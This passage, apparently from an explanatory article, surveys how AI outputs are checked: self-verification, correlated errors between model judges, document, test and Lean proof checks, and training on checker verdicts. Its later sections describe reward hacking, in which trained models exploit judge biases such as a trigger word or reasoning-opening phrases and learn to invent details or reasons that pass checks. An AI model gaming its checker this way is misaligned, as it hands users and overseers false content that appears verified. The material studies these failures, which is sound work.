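The description of the method doesn't explain how MirageCheck found rivals, which have to differ from the candidate, when the models usually repeated their errors on a second attempt. Some repeated answers may have been compatible with the candidate without being identical to it, which would leave a difference to contrast. MirageCheck withdrew many more false acceptances than a simpler method that rejected an answer whenever the second attempt disagreed, so it must have found differences that the simpler method missed.

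In the five-round loop, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, almost exactly where it had started. It cut the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted at least once, from 88% to 43%, but it mainly stopped the loop from making answers worse and corrected few of them.

### How far the medical results carry over

The 71% figure should not be applied to other systems. In a smaller comparison by Jin and colleagues, all five models tested had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 points lower on everyday images than on medical images. The models were also small, and on some datasets they got most questions wrong. A checker that can't interpret a scan has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about it.

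The models' preference for their own errors is more likely to carry over than the 71% figure, since it appeared in all six models, including three specialised in medicine. It is not yet known whether the preference is as strong in large models that check text, but a crossed test on such models could answer this.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

If a model favours its own errors, an obvious remedy is to have a different model do the checking. Software engineers have a similar method, N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several people write the same program independently, and the system goes with the majority of the outputs. Extra versions used to be too expensive for most uses. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the idea again because language models make programs cheap to write.

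The method should greatly reduce failures if the programs fail independently. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs should then both fail on the same run only once in a million. In the classic 1986 test of this assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with one another.

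Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without seeing each other's work. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student, when testing whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed neither error on the specification. The students had also named much the same parts of the task as the hardest. In the terms of the crossed design, these shared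 mistakes were deceptive errors.

A second program can still expose errors when its failures are correlated with the first's. Program 20 failed 936 tests and program 3 failed 2,297. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two tests, but they did so on 325. Comparing them would still have exposed the other 611 failures of program 20. Program 20 is a much worse check on program 8, because it failed all 323 tests that program 8 failed. Comparing these two could have exposed program 8's failures only if the programs had failed in different ways.

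Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper warned that calculations which assume the versions fail independently can overstate the method's reliability, but it did not reject the method.

### Do different models choose the same wrong answer?

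Language models from different companies are less independent than the students were, because their developers may draw on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, counting how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after an adjustment for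 these similarities.

To see what this means for checking, imagine a second model that answers the question itself and accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. Its false acceptance rate is

f = w × m

where w is the share of the generator's wrong answers that fall on questions the checker also gets wrong, and m is the share of those on which both choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues measured m.

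Suppose the generator gets 60 of 100 questions right, the checker gets 80 right, and both are wrong on 15. Then w is 15/40. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 15 questions (m), the checker accepts 9 of the generator's 40 wrong answers, compared with 5 if the models chose among the wrong options at random. The checker also rejects 5 right answers because its own answers to those questions are wrong. In total it accepts 64 answers, although only 60 are right. Kim and colleagues found the same distortion when they used one model's answers to mark another's. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

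The test questions, rather than shared training, can cause models to agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Test writers often include one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, and the answer key may be wrong. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, where such problems may be more common. Errors from these causes would be deceptive errors, and replacing one good model with another would not remove them.

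Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare models with a measure called CAPA, which covers all questions and not only those both models get wrong:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is what one would expect from independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For models with accuracies q₁ and q₂ and questions with k options, it is

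q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(k − 1)

Two models that are each 80% accurate on questions with four options would agree on about 65.3% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Without the correction for chance agreement, accurate models would look similar because both are usually right.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions. The judges had no answer key, and they gave higher scores to models whose choices resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and score remained for all nine judges after the researchers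 adjusted for accuracy. Self-preference therefore seems to extend to similar models, and using a model from another company does not guarantee a neutral judge.

### Why three strong checkers overlapped so little

Newer evidence appears to point the other way. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether a research report or the record of a coding agent's work met a particular requirement. Human annotators had determined the correct verdict in all 2,458 cases. Three of the strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, made largely different errors, with an average overlap of only 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the coding records.

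These figures can't be compared directly with the 60% from Kim and colleagues, which is how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. With a yes-or-no verdict, two checkers that are both wrong always give the same answer, so that measure would be 100% here for any pair of models. The overlap instead measures how often the checkers were wrong about the same case, which is closer to w than to m.

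The overlap is also not adjusted for chance. Peng and colleagues give no formula, but the usual definition divides the errors that two checkers share by all the errors that either makes. At these models' error rates, independent checkers would overlap by about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding records. If that definition applies, the three models shared errors roughly three to four times as often as chance would predict. Despite this correlation, a second checker was still useful because it would have disagreed with about two thirds or more of the first one's mistakes, although the disagreement alone would not have shown which checker was right.

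Differences in leniency may partly explain the low overlap between the checkers' errors. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often demanded things that were optional, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the reports, Claude was the strict checker and GPT-5.4 was one of the lenient ones. A checker can wrongly reject only correct work and wrongly accept only flawed work, so the errors of a strict checker and a lenient one can't overlap much. The worst case for a generate-then-verify system is when both checkers accept the same wrong answer, and an overlap figure that also counts wrong rejections can understate how often that happens.

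### When a different design makes the same errors

A checker with a different design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast, inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model writes no text and only assigns a probability to each permitted answer. The comparison used 5,003 judgements that humans had also made, such as ratings of essays and chatbot replies.

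The researchers selected Jev's 84 most confident errors on rating scales and checked what the three language models had answered. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%. If the errors were independent, the expected figures would be 50.3% and 47.9%. These baselines came from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and human rating, so they already allow for a shared tendency to rate too low or too high.

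The repetition is much higher here than the overlap between the three frontier checkers, partly because the most confident errors are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected, depending on the set of ratings.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Several people had rated 72 of the cases in Jev's sample, and they had disagreed on 62 of them. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention, in which case every model would miss them for the same reason. Rao and Callison-Burch can't separate these explanations from shared training. Shared training is a real possibility for the Decider, because its developers built it on an existing language model and used an OpenAI model to label some of its training examples.

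The shared errors limited how much combining the checkers could help. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model judged every case and passed the ones it was unsure about to a language model. Such a system can beat the language model alone only on cases that the decision model keeps and gets right but the language model would get wrong. With Jev as the decision model, no set of ratings had more than 14 such cases. Even when the researchers chose the best passing threshold in hindsight, combining Jev with one of the three language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Taking the middle verdict of several judges brought no clear gain either. Passing only the uncertain cases to a language model was mainly useful for saving money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much to run as either decision model.

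## Checking against documents, programs and proofs

If two models learned from the same wrong text that a drug is safe in pregnancy, they will agree on this however often they check each other. The drug's official prescribing information does not depend on what either model learned. If that information warns against use in pregnancy, a checker that reads it can reject the claim, even though the checker's training supports it.

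The same error that produced a false answer can still affect any part of the check, because a model usually handles the evidence. It chooses what to search for and interprets the results. It may also write the tests for a program, or the formal statement that a proof has to establish.

### From an answer to single claims

In 2023, Luyu Gao and colleagues published RARR, an early system for checking a finished answer against the web. A model writes questions about the answer, searches for each one and edits the parts that conflict with the results. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes SAFE, which scores an answer instead of editing it. Suppose a model writes about an imaginary painter, Ann Holt: "She trained in Leeds and won the city's art prize twice." SAFE would handle the sentence in four steps.

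1. A model splits it into single claims, one about the training and one about the prize.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, as in "Ann Holt trained in Leeds", and drops claims that have nothing to do with the user's question.
3. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query, up to five times.
4. It compares the claim with the results and labels it supported or not supported.

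A model could get a perfect share of supported claims by writing a single safe sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore also reward length, up to a point. For an answer with S supported and N unsupported claims,

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where K is the number of supported claims a reader would want. With K at 64, an answer with ten supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 0.27. One with 50 supported and ten unsupported claims scores 0.81.

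The researchers ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that people had already judged, and it agreed with them 72% of the time. They then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the people in 19. But the people had judged the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so SAFE had access to more evidence.

Splitting a sentence into simple claims can lose the part that is false. "The bridge closed in 2019 because inspectors found rust" splits into two claims, that the bridge closed in 2019 and that inspectors found rust. Both could be true even if the bridge closed for lack of money. Keeping the full sentence as a third claim would solve this but would require another search. The rewriting step can also introduce errors, because a model that takes "she" to mean the wrong painter will check a claim that nobody made.

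### When the search finds nothing

The system needs a rule for when a search finds no passage that settles a claim. Suppose a search finds a decisive passage for 80% of claims, true or false, and the model reads such passages correctly 95% of the time. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims, 900 of them true. As before, a and f are the acceptance rates for true and false claims.

| If no passage settles the claim | a | f | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
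|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject it | 0.76 | 0.04 | 684 | 4 |
| Accept it | 0.96 | 0.24 | 864 | 24 |

The lenient rule is worse for confabulated content than the table suggests. A search for an invented claim, such as that poetry boosts memory by 27%, will often find nothing decisive because nobody has published a page refuting it. If only 30% of false claims have a passage that settles them, the lenient rule accepts about 72% of false claims and the strict rule accepts 1.5%.

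The strict rule also rejects true claims that few people have written about. This problem is smaller when the claim is about a particular document. If Illingworth and Jack had found a 27% improvement, the figure would be in their paper, so a checker that reads the whole paper and doesn't find the figure has good reason to reject the claim.

### Real pages, wrong support

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist. A simple program can catch this by requesting the page. In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Of the 200 links from Grok 3, 154 led to error pages. Companies have since replaced these tools.

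A working link to a page that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because a page on the right subject can seem to confirm a claim it doesn't settle. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers included something their cited sources didn't support. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were not supported by its sources. Some of those statements may still have been true, since the test measured only whether the sources supported them.

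The page may also repeat the model's own mistake. For example, "vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real laboratory technique, though it sounds like one. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues traced the phrase to scanned articles from the 1950s, where the scanning software had read straight across two columns of text. The phrase entered the training data of language models, which learned to reproduce it, and it has appeared in about 20 scientific papers. A checker that searches for the term will find those papers and may take them as evidence that the technique exists. Pages written by models make this problem worse, because many can repeat the same error. Counting the pages that agree is therefore a poor test unless the checker also works out where each page got the claim.

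### How much searching helps

Models answer short factual questions much more accurately when they search first. GPT-4o got about 38% of the SimpleQA questions right from memory, and in March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version that searched the web. SimpleQA favors search tools because its questions were chosen to have one stable answer that web pages could confirm.

This result also complicates the case for searching only after writing the first answer. Kamoi and colleagues call a test of self-correction "unfair" if the model can search while revising but not while writing the first answer, and they put RARR in this group. Such a test can show that the whole system beats other methods, but not that a later check improves on the best first answer the model could have given. They consider it fair to let a model run code only during revision, because there is no easy way to improve the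 first attempt directly by running code.

Models with web access don't always use it well. In August 2025, OpenAI compared models on typical ChatGPT requests with web browsing switched on. It found at least one major factual error in 22% of o3's answers and 4.8% of those from the reasoning version of GPT-5. Another model with web access checked the answers, and its judgments matched people's on 75% of claims.

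### A wrong program that passes its tests

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. The outputs don't depend on the model's assessment of its code, so execution is good outside evidence, but only about the inputs tested.

Suppose a model writes a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The real rule excludes century years unless they are divisible by 400.

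| Year | Correct answer | Program's answer | In the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | No | Yes |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 | No | Yes | No |

The program passes all three tests, and the test for 2000 even gives the impression that someone thought about century years. If a program is wrong on a share r of inputs, then

chance of passing n random tests = (1 − r)ⁿ

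The leap year program is wrong in three years out of every 400. It has a 47% chance of passing 100 random tests, but testing the year 1900 alone exposes the error. Tests work best on inputs where the candidate and a plausible alternative would give different results. MirageCheck's Contrast step uses the same idea. Random tests have also missed faults in practice, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

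If the same model writes both the program and its tests, the tests can contain the same error as the program. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year may write a test that wrongly expects 1900 to be one. The wrong program then passes a test that a correct program would fail. Running the program still produces output from outside the model, but the model supplied the expected answer used to judge that output.

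One remedy is to take the expected answers from people or a trusted older program. Another is to test a property that every correct output must have. For a program that sorts a list, a tester can check that the output is in order and contains exactly the original items, without knowing the sorted list in advance. This works for problems that are easier to check than to solve. Someone still has to choose the right properties, because a test for order alone would accept a program that always returns an empty list.

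Wrong programs can also pass tests written by professional developers. SWE-bench is a set of faults in real software, and it scores a repair by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the fault. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu ran the developers' full set of tests, and about 8% of the AI-written repairs that had passed failed.

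### What Lean checks

A proof can cover every whole number, which no finite set of tests can do. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer.

Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A person or a model writes a statement and a proof. Small programs called tactics can fill in the details and turn the proof into a long, fully explicit form. The kernel, a minimal program that only checks proofs, then accepts or rejects the result. According to the Lean manual, a faulty tactic can't make the system unsound, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The check therefore doesn't depend on the generator being reliable.

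The kernel itself could have a fault. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let an invalid proof through. The post treats a Lean check as an important signal, but calls for further tests if an AI wrote the code.

One test of a Lean proof is to look for the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. A finished proof must not depend on it. Another test is to list the axioms, the assumptions that the proof takes for granted. An author can add new axioms, but according to the Lean manual, these can make false statements provable, and Lean can't check whether they are consistent. Every step of a proof can therefore be valid even if the proof rests on an invented assumption.

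A proof may pass all these tests and still prove the wrong thing. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One can state it as follows:

for every N, there is a p greater than N such that p and p + 2 are both prime

The twin prime conjecture is that, for every N, there are two primes greater than N that differ by 2. If a model leaves out "greater than N" when translating this into Lean, the numbers 3 and 5 prove the statement for every N. Lean's kernel correctly accepts the proof because it checks the proof only against the formal statement, not against the intended one. If the model's output then presents this as a proof of the twin prime conjecture, that claim is false even though every line of the proof is valid.

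Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator when a proof might be deceptive. Someone first writes the statement, without a proof, in an environment they trust. According to the Lean manual, the tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it in the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. This stops a model from changing the theorem unnoticed. It doesn't show that the original statement was right, and the manual tells users to trust or manually check everything in the file containing the statement, including the definitions it imports. In our example, comparator would catch the missing condition if a person had written the correct statement, but not if they had copied the model's version.

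### What OpenAI's Lean proofs cover

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematical results from an internal model, fewer than half of them with Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Xena reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error.

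The Lean code that accompanies a paper doesn't always check its main theorem, though readers could easily assume it does. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, 290 theorems have Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in the paper's Lean code is only its Corollary 5.4, so Lean has not checked the full result.

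A gap of this kind can be small enough to miss. On 26 October, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no switches so as to meet a list of conditions that involve at most three switches each. It implies that no method can solve every case in a time that grows like 2 to a power much smaller than n. As Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, describes, the paper and the Lean proof give different powers. Leaving out constant factors, these are

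paper: n × log log n / √(log n)

Lean proof: n × (log log n)² / √(log n)

Both powers become vanishingly small compared with n, so the Lean proof is enough to refute the hypothesis. But the square greatly affects the speed. With base-2 logarithms and constants of 1, the paper's power stays below n once n exceeds 65,536. The Lean proof's power stays below n only once n exceeds 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Citing the Lean proof for the faster method is a mistake, because the proof doesn't contain that method.

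Even when a Lean proof proves the right theorem, its argument may differ from the paper's. In December, OpenAI published six papers constructing exotic four-dimensional spheres, which are equivalent to the ordinary sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones. A single exotic sphere disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean has checked a proof that one exists. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the lead paper uses Khovanov homology to tell the spheres apart, while the Lean proof uses a different tool. The Lean proof settles the conjecture without checking the lead paper's argument or the papers' further result that there are infinitely many exotic spheres.

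Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report a similar mismatch between the Lean proof and the written proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, and they prove that this is in general harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop).

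Their theorem covers every possible text, so we can't infer from it how often models mistranslate an ordinary theorem. They also distinguish proving a correctly translated statement from faithfully translating a whole text. In the first case, a valid Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the written proof is nonsense. The mismatch between the two proofs matters to a reader who wants to learn from the written one or reuse a step from it.

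Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers. It comes with a notice that Lean's kernel has checked the proofs, but that people still have to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

### People as checkers

All three kinds of check need a person to open the source, choose the tests or read the formal statement. People can also check an answer directly, but this gets difficult when the answer is long. Hales's list of formalised theorems includes the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. In 1998, Hales announced a proof that relied on extensive computer calculations. After about four years, a panel of twelve referees was 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't vouch for all the calculations. Hales then led a project that finished a formal proof in 2014.

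Referees cannot spend years on each paper when there are 722 at once. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its later manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. These groups have much less to check when a proof is formal, because they can concentrate on the statement and its definitions.

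Most people who check a chatbot's answer are not experts and have no formal statement to read. They often go by how the answer sounds. In a study that Radboud University reported in November 2026, people rated a fluent chatbot that made errors as credible as a curt one that was correct. The two chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show how much more credible a fluent chatbot would seem if it were correct.

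Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if its information is badly wrong (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). A conversational style weakens the common belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement, which otherwise keeps people on their guard. They also found that verification tools can help people become more sceptical.

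A tool that makes people doubt right and wrong answers equally changes their response bias without helping them tell the two apart. A tool that shows readers the exact passage behind a claim is more likely to improve this ability, called discriminability, than a general warning is, because the passage differs between supported and unsupported claims.

### Which confabulations each kind of evidence can reach

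The table applies the three kinds of evidence to different kinds of false content.

| False content | Documents | Running a program | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure credited to a real paper | Yes, if the checker reads the paper | Only if the data are available | No |
| An invented reference | Usually, by searching for the title and authors | It can look the title up in a catalogue | No |
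| A wrong date for an obscure event | Only if someone recorded the date | No | No |
| A program that fails on rare inputs | Seldom | Yes, if a test includes such an input | Yes, if the specification is right |
| A false general theorem | Only if someone has already refuted it | Sometimes, by finding a counterexample | A false statement can't pass a sound check |
| A true theorem that answers the wrong question | By comparison with the original question | Seldom | No |

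A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee but applies to the fewest of the questions people ask models. Most confabulations are about people, events and publications, and a proof about these is no more reliable than the facts it assumes. For example, someone could enter "poetry boosts memory by 27%" into Lean as an axiom and derive valid consequences from it.

Documents can be used to check many more claims than programs or proofs can, but they give weaker guarantees, because a source can be wrong and a model can misread it. They also can't be used to check facts that nobody wrote down. If a user asks what Ann Holt was thinking while she painted, and she left no letters or interviews, a model can produce a plausible answer that no search will contradict. The system will pass that answer on if it treats the lack of contradiction as support, but will decline to answer if it requires a source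 that supports the claim.

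## Training a model on a checker's verdicts

When a checker only filters answers, each of its mistakes affects one answer. Developers also use a checker's verdicts for reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions, the checker scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model then learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, including falsehoods.

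### One training step

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of checking errors in this kind of training. They describe a common method called GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

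Suppose someone asks a model where the imaginary painter Ann Holt was born. She was born in York, but the model doesn't know this. It answers four times: "Ann Holt was born in Leeds in 1871, above her father's print shop", "Possibly Bradford", and twice "I don't know". The checker, another model without documents, accepts the detailed sentence about Leeds. The table shows the advantages under this checker and under an exact check against the right answer. In the columns without a penalty, an accepted answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With a penalty, a rejected answer earns −1 and "I don't know" still earns 0.

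| Answer | Judge, no penalty | Exact check, no penalty | Judge, penalty | Exact check, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, with details | +1.73 | 0 | +1.41 | −1 |
| "Possibly Bradford" | −0.58 | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |
| "I don't know" (each) | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

In the first column, training makes the invented details more likely and discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages the rejected guess. One step changes the model very little, but over thousands of questions the model can learn that confident detail is rewarded, whatever the subject. The exact check without a penalty gives all four answers the same reward, so the model learns nothing from this example. Only the exact check with a penalty rewards the honest answer.

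### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

If a checker errs at random, its average reward is its true acceptance rate a for right answers and its false acceptance rate f for wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so learning depends on the difference a − f, whereas filtering depends on the ratio a/f. The medical image models that accepted 81% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones would still push training in the right direction, but weakly.

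Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on the MATH-500 problems with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed with 30% reversed.

Checker errors that depend on a feature of the answer are more dangerous, because the model can reproduce that feature. In an experiment with arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another study, the judge tended to accept phrases that normally introduce a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became one such phrase.

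People would notice these failures quickly. A judge that accepts claims more readily when they contain an exact figure could do more lasting harm, because training would reward figures like the invented 27%.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

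score = real quality + bias + noise

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when training raises the score through bias while real quality stalls or falls.

In 2022, three OpenAI researchers measured how this develops. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a judge with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller judges on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against the small judges and tracked the large judge's score. That score first rose and then fell. For picking the best of n answers and for reinforcement learning, it followed

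best of n: score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and return to its starting value when d is 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

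Noise alone doesn't explain the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues show that selecting for the score should still improve quality, though by less than the score indicates, if quality follows a bell curve and the noise is independent of quality and either follows a bell curve or stays within narrow limits. They also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original answers, a common precaution, but in their experiments this worked no better than stopping the training earlier.

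More labels help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under a simplified model of the problem, the possible gain grows roughly with

√(smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence allowed. If labels are the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge in place of people fitted this pattern closely. The formula also suggests allowing the model to move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the number of labels grows.

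Many judges now score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and counted those that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

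With the weak judge, the three models rejected 39% of the new medical credits early in training and 65% at the end. Before training, false acceptances were only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the model's medical answers. That figure is a share of verdicts, not of new credits, but the contrast shows why an error rate measured before training can be a poor guide to what the model will learn. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. One common error was to credit an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required claim.

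Using a stronger judge did not fix gaps in the rubric. With the rubric, the three frontier models preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 86% of the questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but scored 0.85 points lower for factual correctness on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors and other unwanted content. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test whether changing the weights would prevent this.

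### Exact checks and model judges as rewards

Exact checks mostly fail by rejecting right answers. A program that compares a final answer with the answer key may not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 99% of the answers such programs accepted on mathematics problems were right, but that the programs rejected 14% of right answers on average. Model judges tend to fail by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, according to figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16% of right answers and accepted 34% of wrong ones.

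Huang, Zeng and colleagues checked answers with a program, then used a small model to recheck those the program rejected. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when trained with the program alone.

They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, the judge's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. It did worse as a source of rewards because the generator learned to exploit it, and the best score was 55.6%. Judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning were much harder to fool with empty or garbled answers, and one showed no sign of being exploited in training.

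Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that judges without reasoning were exploitable at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though the larger ones took longer to exploit. This appears to contradict the result from Huang, Zeng and colleagues, but the tasks differ in an important way. Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave their judges the right answer to compare with, while Liu and colleagues had theirs rate open-ended replies.

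An exact check also misses errors in anything it doesn't test. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a checker that tested only outcomes did no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones. A model trained on such a checker's verdicts can learn to give the right answer and invent the reasons for it.

### Training models to check themselves

Training can also target the check itself. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train a model on written examples of checking, which they call verification traces. A trace about Ann Holt could look like this:

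1. The model answers that she was born in Leeds.
2. A larger model writes a related question, such as which county she was born in.
3. The first model answers this without seeing its first answer, and says Lancashire.
4. It answers the original question again with the county in view, and says Preston.
5. The larger model judges that Leeds and Preston conflict, and the trace ends in "I don't know".

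The researchers kept only traces in which a correct first answer passed the check or a wrong one failed it, then trained the first model to write the whole trace itself.

Ordinary training on this text would also teach the model to write "Leeds". The researchers therefore mask the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −Σ log p(token), summed only over the stages without false content

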